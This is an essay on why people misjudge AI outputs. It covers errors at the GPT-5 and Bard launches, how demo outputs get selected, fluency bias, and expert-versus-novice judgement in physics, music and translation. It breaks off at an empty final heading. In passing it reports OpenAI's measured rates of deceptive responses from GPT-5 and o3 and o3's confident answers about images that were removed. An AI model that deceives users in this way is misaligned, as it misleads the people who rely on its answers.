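During the GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025, a presenter asked the model for a refresher on the Bernoulli effect and on why aircraft are shaped the way they are. The Bernoulli effect is the drop in a fluid's pressure where it flows faster. GPT-5's answer was that air passing over the curved top of a wing has farther to travel in the same time, so it moves faster and its pressure falls. According to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, the presenter called this a "high quality answer".

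The answer is wrong about why the air speeds up. The air above the wing doesn't reach the back edge at the same time as the air below, and nothing forces it to. In the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, the aerodynamicist Holger Babinsky describes filming pulses of smoke as they passed a wing. The smoke above had already left the wing when the smoke below reached the back edge. Babinsky attributes lift to the wing curving the airflow, which lowers the pressure above the wing and raises it below.

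The presenter may not have known this. The answer may also have sounded right, or seemed good compared with what older models wrote. The team may have had little time to check it before the launch. More than one of these can be true. Psychologists have tested some of these explanations, though mostly on students rather than model builders.

### Knowledge changes what people notice

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics each sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper.

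The undergraduates mostly sorted the problems by the objects in them, putting blocks on inclined planes in one pile and rotating things in another. The PhD students grouped problems that depended on the same law of physics, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

In a follow-up, Chi and colleagues wrote two problems that were worded in terms of energy but required the conservation of momentum. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted both under energy.

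Someone who judges a demo this way checks that it contains the right elements. GPT-5's answer mentioned a curved wing, faster air and lower pressure, which all belong in a correct explanation. An aerodynamicist would also check the explanation of why the air speeds up, which GPT-5 got wrong.

The sorting study was small, and sorting problems is not the same as finding mistakes. Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three introductory classes (*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*) and got contrasting results, so the eight undergraduates in the original study may not have been typical beginners.

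Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that people need much the same knowledge to recognize good work as to produce it. In their best-known finding, students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but rated themselves at the 62nd.

A less famous part of the paper more closely resembles judging a demo. After 84 students had taken a 20-question grammar test, the 17 in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back to mark five other students' tests. The weaker students' marks were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, and the stronger students' by about 1.8. The average correlation between marks and true scores was 0.37 for the weaker students and 0.66 for the stronger ones.

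The finding about self-assessment is disputed. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) points out that a student who scores close to 0 has little room to guess too low, and one who scores close to 100 has little room to guess too high. Weak students will therefore overestimate themselves on average, and strong students underestimate themselves, even if both judge their own work equally well. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 students to predict their grades in a statistics exam, and a model containing only random error and these limits fitted the predictions almost perfectly. They conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation.

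Shortly before that paper appeared, Dunning answered a related objection in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). Critics had pointed out that the usual studies use one test both to rank people and to check their self-assessments, so someone who has bad luck on it looks both unskilled and overconfident. Dunning cites studies that avoid this problem and still find the effect. In one, researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam they were predicting, and the effect shrank but remained. In another, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of resuscitation, and only three of the 36 realized it before they saw a video of themselves. Hiller also argues that a 2020 study often cited against the effect probably got its result from the way the researchers converted people's answers to an IQ scale.

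Most of this dispute has little bearing on demos, because builders who judge a demo are judging the model's work rather than their own. The marking experiment measured that kind of judgement, and the limits on guessing one's own score can't explain its result. But it involved only 36 students, and it is unsurprising that people who don't know a grammar rule mark it badly. Model builders also differ from the weakest students in a class because they are highly skilled people working outside their field, and many of them know they aren't aerodynamicists.

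Dunning adds that people are most overconfident when they have a neat but wrong theory. For example, £100 invested at 5 percent interest, compounded every year, grows to £265 in 20 years. People who think it grows by the same amount each year answer £200 and are quite sure of it, while people with no theory are more aware that they don't know. Someone who learned at school that the air above a wing has to catch up with the air below has such a theory, and would have no reason to doubt GPT-5's answer.

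### Smooth answers seem truer

People tend to believe and like things that are easy to take in. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, participants were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the colour of the text made them easy to read against the background. A year earlier, Reber, Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman had found that people liked simple pictures more when the experimenters made them easier to see.

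Repetition has a similar effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same.

The explanation GPT-5 gave has both advantages. In *How do wings work?*, Babinsky describes it as "common, quick, sounds logical" and notes that it gives the correct answer, since wings do produce lift. When Babinsky asks school audiences who has heard it, about 95 percent raise their hands, and only a handful know that it is wrong. It has also appeared in aircraft manuals for pilots.

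In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who knew enough to reject them. Fluency therefore can't fully explain why specialists and builders disagree, since it affects both. It probably misleads readers most when they know nothing that contradicts the text.

Fluency may once have been a useful clue to accuracy, because a person who writes clearly about wings has often studied them. It is a much weaker clue with a language model, which can write just as clearly when it is wrong. However, the experiments used short statements and simple pictures, and the effects were modest. They don't show how much fluency matters to a builder who has spent a week preparing a demo.

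### Choosing the best output without seeing the errors

A demo is also a selected output. Suppose one in ten of a model's outputs is good and the attempts are independent. The chance of getting at least one good output in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A specialist can pick out that output to show, and the audience will see good work from a model that fails nine times in ten.

A curator who can't see the errors might choose the most polished of those 20 attempts. If polish is unrelated to correctness, that output still has only a 10 percent chance of being right. Choosing from 1,000 attempts would produce a more polished output with the same 10 percent chance.

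Even a fairly knowledgeable curator will often choose badly. Twenty attempts contain, on average, two good outputs and 18 faulty ones. A curator who recognizes half of the faulty ones is left with nine of them and the two good ones, so the most polished output is good about 18 percent of the time. A curator who recognizes nine out of ten faulty outputs is left with about two of them, and the most polished output is good about half the time.

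Polish is sometimes a sign of correctness. If a web app looks finished and responds to every click, that is some evidence that it works, so choosing the best-looking app probably helps. Choosing explanations this way may do harm, because a simple false explanation is often easier to present than a complicated true one.

The attempts may not be independent either. If a model learned the wrong explanation of lift from its training data, it may repeat that explanation in all 20 answers, leaving no correct one to choose. A specialist would discover this after reading two or three of them, but a curator who doesn't know the subject would probably be reassured that all 20 agree.

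At the GPT-5 launch, one of the presenters chose among the model's outputs in front of the audience. The presenter pasted the same request, for a web app to help the presenter's partner learn French, into several browser tabs, explained that the answers vary a lot, and suggested picking whichever one you prefer. The presenter first called the second result "not my favorite" but then liked its mouse game better than the first one's. The presenter had French-speaking relatives and could confirm that a translation was right, but most of the remarks were about how the apps looked and played. Viewers were also told that they didn't need to understand the code.

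Choosing the task is also a form of selection, and it can make an honest demo misleading. The blogger behind Elegant Hack, who teaches a course, asked a model for a sketchnote, a page of notes that combines words and drawings. The model did fine with a famous business book that people had already sketchnoted many times, but it was "completely incompetent" with an obscure academic paper of the kind the course assigns. A demo using only the famous book would not have shown that failure.

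Google's December 2023 Gemini video went beyond selection. It appeared to show the model watching someone draw a duck and commenting aloud in real time. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, recounts Bloomberg's report that Google had made the video by giving the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, replied that the video was "completely real", that the prompts and responses were genuine, and that Google had shortened some parts and disclosed this in the video.

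Hsiao's defence covers the words the model produced, but viewers could easily have misjudged how fast it answered and what input it had received. Missing knowledge and fluency can't explain this case, because Google's staff knew how they had made the video. Selection and the wish for a striking launch explain it much better. A specialist in drawing or ducks couldn't have found the problem, since the answers about the duck were fine.

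### Better than last year's model

Builders spend much of their time comparing a new model with the previous one. At the GPT-5 launch, a presenter asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o for a eulogy for OpenAI's retiring models. The presenter found a line by GPT-4o generic and template-like, and thought GPT-5's text had "a lot more rhythm and beat". OpenAI's written announcement also showed, side by side, the two models' poems about a widow in Kyoto who keeps finding her late husband's socks in strange places.

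A poet would be more likely to compare GPT-5's poem with good poems by people. The poet and the builder could agree about every line, and agree that the poem is better than GPT-4o's, but still disagree about whether it is good.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports many of its figures as comparisons with earlier models. With web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. That could mean a drop from 20 percent to 11 percent, or from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. A builder who remembers the older model will be pleased in both cases, but a specialist who has to rely on the answers needs to know the actual error rate.

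The same person can apply both standards. The Elegant Hack blogger was excited when a model produced a version of Tetris with pieces made of fruit, and calls such quick prototypes "magical". The blogger also thinks the code would break if someone tried to turn it into a finished product. The blogger's knowledge of software was the same in both judgements, so the difference here must come from whether the game was meant as a prototype or a product.

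This explanation has limits, because builders do sometimes compare their models with professionals. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test covering more than 40 occupations. Minutes before the demo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared talking to GPT-5 with talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", which invited people to judge it by an expert's standard. The demo's account of lift is also false whatever the standard, even though it might pass as school homework because some textbooks contain it.

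### Launches reward speed and striking results

Google introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing. In an advertisement, someone asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004.

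The mistake may have started from a true statement. In September 2022 astronomers announced the first such picture taken with the Webb telescope, and "its first" is easily confused with "the first". An astronomer would notice the difference at once, but a marketing employee who didn't know the history would see a plausible claim about a famous new telescope, written simply enough for a child. Missing knowledge and fluent writing could therefore both explain why the error was missed. Haste probably contributed too, since Google was trying to keep up with a competitor and a quick search would have revealed the error.

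The wrong charts at the GPT-5 launch are a different case, because anyone who can read a bar chart could have found the mistake. Landymore (2025), in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, describes a chart of coding scores on which the bar for GPT-5's 52.8 percent was nearly twice as tall as the bar for the 69.1 percent of an older model, o3. o3's bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o's 30.8 percent.

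OpenAI's staff knew that 69.1 is more than 52.8. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Altman blamed human error by tired people working late and said that a lot comes together in the last hours before a livestream. Tech.co notes that OpenAI would have been reluctant to admit it if GPT-5 had made the charts, but haste explains why the staff missed the errors whoever or whatever made them. The errors in this chart and in another one, about how often the model deceives users, both made GPT-5 look better than it was. That could be a coincidence, or people may have checked a welcome result less carefully than they would a disappointing one.

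Companies also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, when news of Bard's error spread, although a Google event that day may also have disappointed investors. The incentive to impress people can explain why a company chooses a spectacular task, edits a video or keeps to a tight schedule, but someone who looks carefully at a wrong answer and believes it must also lack the knowledge or the time to check it.

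### What builders know about their models

Builders have usually seen far more failures than the public has. According to OpenAI's announcement, when researchers removed the pictures from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing pictures 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. In a sample representing ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 2.1 percent of the responses GPT-5 gave after reasoning, down from 4.8 percent for o3. OpenAI and its partners also spent 5,000 hours on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model behave badly.

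Builders therefore don't believe whatever their model writes, but knowing how often it fails doesn't enable them to recognize a particular failure. An engineer who knows that 2 percent of responses are deceptive can't tell from that number whether the one on the screen is. Finding the error in an answer about wings still requires knowledge of the subject.

People who work with a model for a long time do learn its habits. While showing the French app, the presenter mentioned that GPT-5 "really likes purple", which a viewer who had seen only one purple website could not have known.

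Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) measured this kind of expertise in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They first gave nine people 60 articles, half of them generated by GPT-4o, and asked them to identify the generated ones. Five of the nine often used language models for writing work such as editing. The other four used them for other things or not at all.

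| | Frequent users for writing (5) | Others (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated articles recognized | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called generated | about 4% | about 52% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The people without this experience did little better than guessing, but were nearly as confident as the frequent users. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. The frequent users had no training or feedback on their answers, but they knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where a model uses alternatives such as "notes".

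The five frequent users judged 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one of them.

Individual results were less reliable. One of the five recognized 16.7 percent of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of those that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, recognized 80 percent of its articles but also mistook 30 percent of the human ones for AI. Three others who didn't know Claude didn't have this problem. Russell and colleagues didn't choose the five at random. They found one person who was very good at the task and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

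Recognizing generated text doesn't require knowing its subject. A builder or an editor who uses models every day may be able to tell that a model wrote an article about wings, but not whether the physics is right. An aerodynamicist who rarely uses models may find a mistake in the physics without realizing that the article was generated.

### Trusting a model outside one's own field

Specialists lose their advantage when they ask a model about something outside their field. An aerodynamicist who laughs at GPT-5's explanation of lift may accept its advice about a contract, because it takes a lawyer to notice the errors there. Nielsen calls this pattern amnesia, after Michael Crichton's remark about newspaper readers.

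Some people remember the mistakes a model makes in their own field when they judge its work in another. A software engineer in *LLMs and KiCad*, a discussion on the PedalPCB forum, assumes that a model makes about as many mistakes in circuits as in software. This is only a guess, since a model could be much better or worse at one than the other.

The engineer still uses Claude for guitar pedals, but to check designs rather than create them. With its help, the engineer built a program that turns circuit diagrams into simulations, as well as checks for mistakes such as a component connected backwards. The engineer also asks it what would happen if the power supply were filtered differently, and says Anthropic's models can provide a lot of electrical engineering knowledge that the engineer lacks.

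Using a model this way limits the harm its mistakes can do. If Claude misses a fault, the engineer is no worse off than without the check, unless a clean result makes the engineer less careful. If Claude reports a fault that isn't there, the engineer loses some time looking for it. If Claude had made the design alone, a mistake could go straight into the finished pedal.

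## When are the experts wrong, or divided?

An aerodynamicist who rejects GPT-5's account of lift can film smoke passing a wing to show what really happens, but a musician who calls a generated melody lifeless has no such test. The musician may have heard a real fault, or may just dislike the style or have guessed that a machine wrote it.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's quick judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which such judgements failed, while Klein had studied people whose judgements worked, such as experienced fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as recognition. For example, neonatal intensive care nurses could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood test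 showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how.

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for this kind of skill:

1. The surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
2. The person has had long practice with those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the infection himself.

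Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expert judgement only under specifiable conditions. These conditions apply to particular tasks, so someone can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor, for instance, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud.

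The table applies the two conditions to a repair technician, an engineer and a literary critic.

| Judgement | Valid cues? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Technician: a new battery will fix this phone | Yes | Within an hour |
| Technician: this repair will last two years | Some | Patchy, because customers may go elsewhere |
| Engineer: this bolt will fit | Yes | At assembly |
| Engineer: this part will survive ten years of vibration | Yes | Years later, unless somebody runs a test |
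| Critic: this line breaks the metre | Yes | Immediate, by counting syllables and stresses |
| Critic: this poem is good | Unclear | Mostly other people's opinions |

The technician and the engineer meet the conditions for much of their work. The engineer can also replace intuition with a calculation or a test when feedback would take too long. Kahneman and Klein mention engineers among the professionals who tend to refuse questions outside their area. They suggest that these professionals learn where their knowledge ends from clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

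The critic's last judgement is different because nothing happens later to prove it right or wrong. Critics get feedback from teachers, editors and other critics, but it mainly teaches them to predict what those people will say. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study agreed with each other far more than lay judges did. This shows that they shared a standard, but they would also agree if they had all learned the same fashion.

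A critic may feel as certain about a poem's quality as about its metre. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because correct and mistaken intuitions can feel the same.

### Musicians who couldn't pick out the machine

Musicians get plenty of feedback on wrong notes but rarely find out whether they were right about who or what composed a piece. A conservatory education may therefore not teach them to identify machine-made music.

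In *MuSpike*, Liang, Tang and Zeng (2025) tested 13 experts with academic training in music, 15 amateurs who had learned an instrument and 48 people without training. The listeners heard clips of up to 30 seconds without being told where they came from, and labeled each one "human", "AI" or "uncertain". The experts were right 78.67 percent of the time, the amateurs 82.85 percent and the untrained listeners 58.55 percent. The experts recognized only 28.2 percent of the human pieces.

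The overall percentages are less informative than they look, because 750 of the 810 pieces came from machines. Somebody who answered "AI" every time would have been right about 93 percent of the pieces, more than any of the three groups. The figures for the untrained listeners are also inconsistent. Liang and colleagues report that this group was right 58.55 percent of the time overall, but less than half the time about the human pieces and about each model's pieces. The overall figures may leave out the "uncertain" answers.

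The 28.2 percent is more striking because each of the 60 human pieces had at least four expert ratings. Liang and colleagues suggest that the experts had high standards and mistook simpler human pieces for machine work. The mix of pieces may also have contributed, because experts who heard several weak machine pieces in a row had good reason to expect another.

In *MuSpike*, amateurs judged the best model more harshly than experts did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave it an average of 2.31 for pleasantness, compared with 2.24 from untrained listeners and 1.56 from amateurs. In *TASTE*, listeners with more musical training gave lower ratings, but they needed only two years of lessons to qualify for that group and may have had more in common with the amateurs in *MuSpike* than with the experts. The models in *MuSpike* were experimental networks that imitate the pulses of nerve cells,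 and all three groups preferred the human music.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (Seo, 2026) reports a closer result for a model trained on themes from Beethoven's piano sonatas. Fifty-three people heard one excerpt by Beethoven and one by the model, and said which they thought a human had written. Among the 20 with at least 11 years of musical education, nine chose Beethoven, nine chose the model and two were unsure. Among all 53, 21 chose Beethoven and 30 chose the model.

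Seo's conclusion that even experts can't distinguish the model's music from Beethoven's is too strong for a test of one pair of excerpts. The pair might have included an untypical passage of Beethoven or an unusually good one by the model. Only 18 answers were definite, and nine of them were correct. With so few answers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 74 percent, so musicians like these might still do clearly better than chance.

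Seo's study also shows how unstable a listener's verdict can be. The listeners compared two versions of the model on several pairs of excerpts, rating style, flow and texture before giving an overall preference. For one prompt, the detailed ratings strongly favoured the new version, but the overall preferences leaned towards the old one. For another result, which combined two similar prompts, it was the other way round. Seo attributes the mismatch to superficial overall impressions and relies on the detailed ratings. But listeners may have cared about something the three ratings didn't cover, and a mix-up in the labels could also produce the mismatch.

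### How much experts agree with each other

*MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports expert ratings of 2,748 clips from 31 music models. The 14 experts were two teachers and 12 students from conservatories. Five of them rated each clip from 1 to 5 for overall musical impression and for how well it matched the written request.

*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses these ratings to measure how well one expert agrees with the average of the others. For musical impression, the rank correlation was 0.605 over all clips but only 0.252 among clips from the same model. The correlation was 0.98 when the experts' ratings were used to rank whole models instead of clips.

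These figures are compatible because the models differed greatly in quality. Experts can easily agree that a good model's clips are better than a poor model's, and averaging ratings over many clips cancels out much of their disagreement about single ones. Clips from the same model are more alike, so personal taste and lapses of attention have more influence on how experts rank them. The average of the other experts is also imprecise because only four others rated each clip. An expert might agree somewhat better with the average of a large panel.

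The low figure matters for demos because people usually choose a demo from one model's outputs. Two conservatory students could agree completely about which model is best and still pick different clips from it to show. They would probably agree a little more about which clip fits the request, since the correlation within a model was 0.33 for that judgment.

Even these figures may overstate agreement among musicians in general. Liu and colleagues mixed real human recordings into each batch and threw out the scores of any expert who rated one below 3. This removes careless raters, but it could also remove a careful one who disliked the recording. They also played the same clip twice and rejected raters whose scores differed too much, a check that doesn't penalize unusual taste.

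Experts in business disagree even more. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, 27 experts with at least five years of experience in their fields scored about 300 machine-generated product ideas. Their agreement on exact scores was close to zero for several qualities, and sometimes negative. They agreed more about which ideas belonged in the top half, but two people who each chose half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on that measure, compared with 0 on the measure for exact scores.

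A language model usually predicted an expert's scores better when given examples of that expert's earlier scores than when given other experts' scores. This is better evidence that these experts weren't just scoring at random. Each expert apparently had a fairly consistent standard, but the standards differed, so averaging their scores could produce a ranking that none of them would defend.

### What an "AI" label does to a rating

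Experts can also react to who made a work instead of to the work. In 2006 Moffat and Kelly played music by people and by computers to a small group and asked them to rate it and guess its origin. According to *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (2022), participants preferred the pieces they believed were made by people, whatever the genre. *A survey on the uptake of Music AI Software* adds that the bias against computer music was stronger in musicians than in non-musicians.

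If listeners prefer the pieces they believe a person wrote, that doesn't prove bias, because enjoying a piece may lead them to conclude that a person wrote it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to control what listeners know about who wrote each piece.

Suppose violinists rate a human piece labeled with its composer's name 4 out of 5 on average, and a generated piece labeled "AI" 2 out of 5. If similar violinists hear both pieces without labels and rate them 4 and 3, the music explains one point of the two-point gap and the labels probably explain the other. A more direct way to test for bias is to play everyone the same piece and change only the label, so that any difference in ratings must come from the label.

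In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, 249 people watched the same AI-made video of piano music and painting. Some were told that an AI had made it, and others that two named artists had. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group was less moved by the video (3.17 against 4.09) and credited the artist with less sensitivity (4.03 against 5.84). *Defending humankind* describes four more experiments, with 1,708 people in total, in which the same artwork was less popular when it was labeled as AI-made.

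Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, found a smaller effect. They played AI-generated tracks to 178 people in three groups. The group that believed the tracks were film soundtracks liked them best, rating them 3.18 out of 5 on average. The group that knew they were AI-generated gave them 2.88. The third group, which expected a mixture of human and AI music and had to guess which was which, gave them 2.87.

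The third group heard the tracks without labels but was no more generous than the group that knew. Hiding the label therefore doesn't remove suspicion, and asking people to spot the machine's work may encourage it. In *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, Colton, Cook and colleagues argue that researchers have worsened the bias against creative software with such tests. Stammer and colleagues' comparison has another weakness, because the label "film soundtrack" may suggest drama and a large budget as well as a human composer.

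When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for each person's attitude to AI and other characteristics, the difference between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible range ran from about zero to 0.43, so the label may well have had some effect. The music generator made a larger difference, with tracks from Suno scoring 0.59 points higher than those from Stable Audio.

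Participants' self-rated musical competence did not noticeably affect how much they liked the tracks. Earlier studies that Stammer and colleagues review had mixed results on experts. In a 2021 study, music experts were more critical of AI music than other people were, while a 2024 experiment with piano performances found a bias against AI that didn't depend on musical expertise. A 2022 study found a bias among practitioners of Irish folk music, the kind of people who judged Sturm's generated jigs.

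People may also judge a piece differently in private and in public. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports on three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general terms, 88 percent of consumers preferred music by people. After listening to a song for up to a minute, they rated it equally highly whether it was labeled "AI" or "human-made", but they were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse the AI version. The pattern didn't appear with poetry. The studies didn't test whether musicians behave the same way. If they do, a musician's public criticism could be harsher than their blind rating.

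### Threatened livelihoods

A composer whose commissions are disappearing has a reason to find fault with generated music. In a study by Stammer and colleagues, some participants objected to AI music because it might replace musicians or because companies had trained models on artists' work without consent. One wrote that it "undermines and abuses artists". These participants were mostly psychology students and people from an online panel. Working musicians presumably feel more strongly about this, which could bias their judgement even if they try to be fair.

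The experiments don't show how large this effect is. *Defending humankind* attributes the bias to a threat to people's belief that creativity is uniquely human, and a retired accountant could feel that threat as much as a composer. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to compare equally trained musicians, some whose incomes are at risk and some whose aren't, and give both groups the same pieces with different labels.

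Experts with a financial interest in the outcome can still raise valid objections. If a composer points out parallel fifths in a generated chorale, anyone who reads music can check. The composer's interest matters more when the complaint is that a melody has no soul, because nobody can check that. A blind comparison is especially useful in such cases. The same caution applies to builders, whose salaries and shares may depend on people liking the demo.

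### Outside experts who were more generous than the builder

Outside experts can also be easier to please than the person who built the model. In *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) trained a small language model to propose scientific hypotheses. Bouras, a medical student with research training, rated 30 of its outputs from 1 to 5. Three outside experts in clinical medicine, AI and computational biology then rated 15 outputs without knowing how the model worked or how Bouras had trained it.

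| Quality | Bouras (30 outputs) | Outside experts (15 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| Usefulness | 3.30 | 4.18 |
| Soundness | 3.17 | 3.76 |
| Overall | 3.10 | 3.84 |

The different mixes of subjects in the two sets don't explain the gap. The experts rated equal numbers of biomedical, AI and cross-disciplinary hypotheses. Weighting the three subjects equally in Bouras's ratings lowers the overall average to about 3.0, which slightly widens the gap.

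Knowing what each answer should have been may have made Bouras stricter. The model received the background to a real paper and had to propose that paper's hypothesis. Bouras noticed that it sometimes proposed a more generic hypothesis or substituted a plausible but different mechanism. Experts who judged the outputs without the original papers could easily have found such a hypothesis useful.

Each outside expert also rated hypotheses from all three subject areas, so the clinician sometimes judged AI research and was probably closer to a lay judge there. The three still agreed very closely on soundness (0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately on overall quality (0.447). In *InsightPro*, by contrast, experts agreed least on soundness. *CrossTrace* had only 15 hypotheses and three raters, so a larger study may not find such high agreement.

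### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose a thousand people enjoy a generated pop song and a composer finds its harmony dull. If the song is meant to give listeners pleasure, it has succeeded, whatever the composer thinks of the chords. The composer might still be right that they will be sick of it after ten plays, but that is a prediction about the listeners, which can be checked against their behaviour.

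One objection is that people's first reactions are a poor measure of what they could enjoy. Someone who studies harmony for a few years may come to love music that once sounded like noise, and may find old favourites thin. This is a good reason to teach people about music and let composers recommend things, but a weaker reason to tell the thousand listeners that they are mistaken now, since they may never take the lessons and already get what they want from the song.

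Suppose a model designs a steel bracket to hold a 40-kilogram air conditioner above a pavement. If the bracket bends under 30 kilograms, people's admiration for its shape is no reason to install it. An engineer's opinion carries more weight because the engineer can better predict what the bracket will do. But if the engineer expects the bracket to fail and it survives a properly designed load test, the engineer was wrong. Designing that test still takes engineering knowledge, for example to account for years of wind and rust as well as a single heavy load.

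The two cases also differ in who suffers from a bad decision. A listener who dislikes the song can skip it, but a pedestrian under the air conditioner didn't choose the bracket and can't inspect it. The buyer's satisfaction therefore isn't enough to justify using the bracket.

Most products need more than one kind of judge. A buyer can reasonably reject a bracket for being ugly, and a recording engineer may know better than a song's fans whether it will distort on a cheap speaker. The right judge can also depend on how the output is used. A generated poem in a birthday card has to please the person who opens it, whatever a poet thinks of the rhymes. But if someone enters the same poem for a prize that poets award for craft, the poets' opinion is the one that counts.

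## How much do evaluation results change when experts do the judging?

Machine translation is the best-documented case of a result that changed with its judges, because several teams had different people score the same translations.

### Human parity in translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), bilingual crowd workers scored translations one sentence at a time. The researchers defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations.

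This definition makes parity easier to reach with poor judges. A judge who scores at random will give machines and people about the same average score, and so will a judge who can't see the machine's mistakes.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* The translators compared human and machine translations of the same text, either as single sentences or as whole articles. When judging faithfulness to the Chinese, they preferred the machine version of single sentences 50 percent of the time and the human version 41 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With whole articles, they preferred the human version 52 percent of the time and the machine version 37 percent, a significant difference. They found the human English more fluent in both cases.

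Professional judges overturned the result on faithfulness only when they could also see the rest of the article. Chinese, for example, often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he", "she" or "they". A judge who sees only one sentence can't tell whether the choice is right.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found that about half of the Chinese test material had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate again. When the researchers used only articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations. The professional translators in their study also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did, and agreed more with each other.

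### Marking each error

A single score for a sentence doesn't show what the judge objected to. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) instead had professional translators mark every error, with the whole document in view, and record its type and severity. Errors added points, so a lower total meant a better translation. A major error added 5 points, most minor errors added 1, and a minor punctuation error added 0.1. A sentence too garbled to separate into individual errors added 25.

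Suppose a German medicine leaflet contains the sentence "Sie dürfen die Tabletten nicht mit Milch einnehmen", which means "You must not take the tablets with milk".

| Translation | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't have to take the tablets with milk." | Wrong meaning (major) | 5 |
| "You must not the tablets with the milk take." | Word order (minor), unnecessary "the" (minor) | 2 |

Someone who reads only the English will prefer the first translation because nothing looks wrong with it. The second is clumsy but keeps the patient from making a mistake, and it scores three points better. Under these weights, which are a choice, a translation with six minor errors would lose to one with a single major error. That ranking may be wrong for a medicine leaflet and right for a hotel brochure.

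Freitag and colleagues applied the method to leading systems from a 2020 translation competition, for English into German and Chinese into English. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic scores based on language models matched the professionals' judgements better than the crowd workers' ratings did.

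The competition's organizers later adopted a related method. In 2024, professional annotators marked the faulty parts of each translation before scoring it, according to the report on that year's results by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues. By then, general language models were competing with specialized translation systems. The 2018 dispute is therefore weak evidence of how well current models translate, but any test could have the same problem with its judges.

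### English teachers and crowd workers

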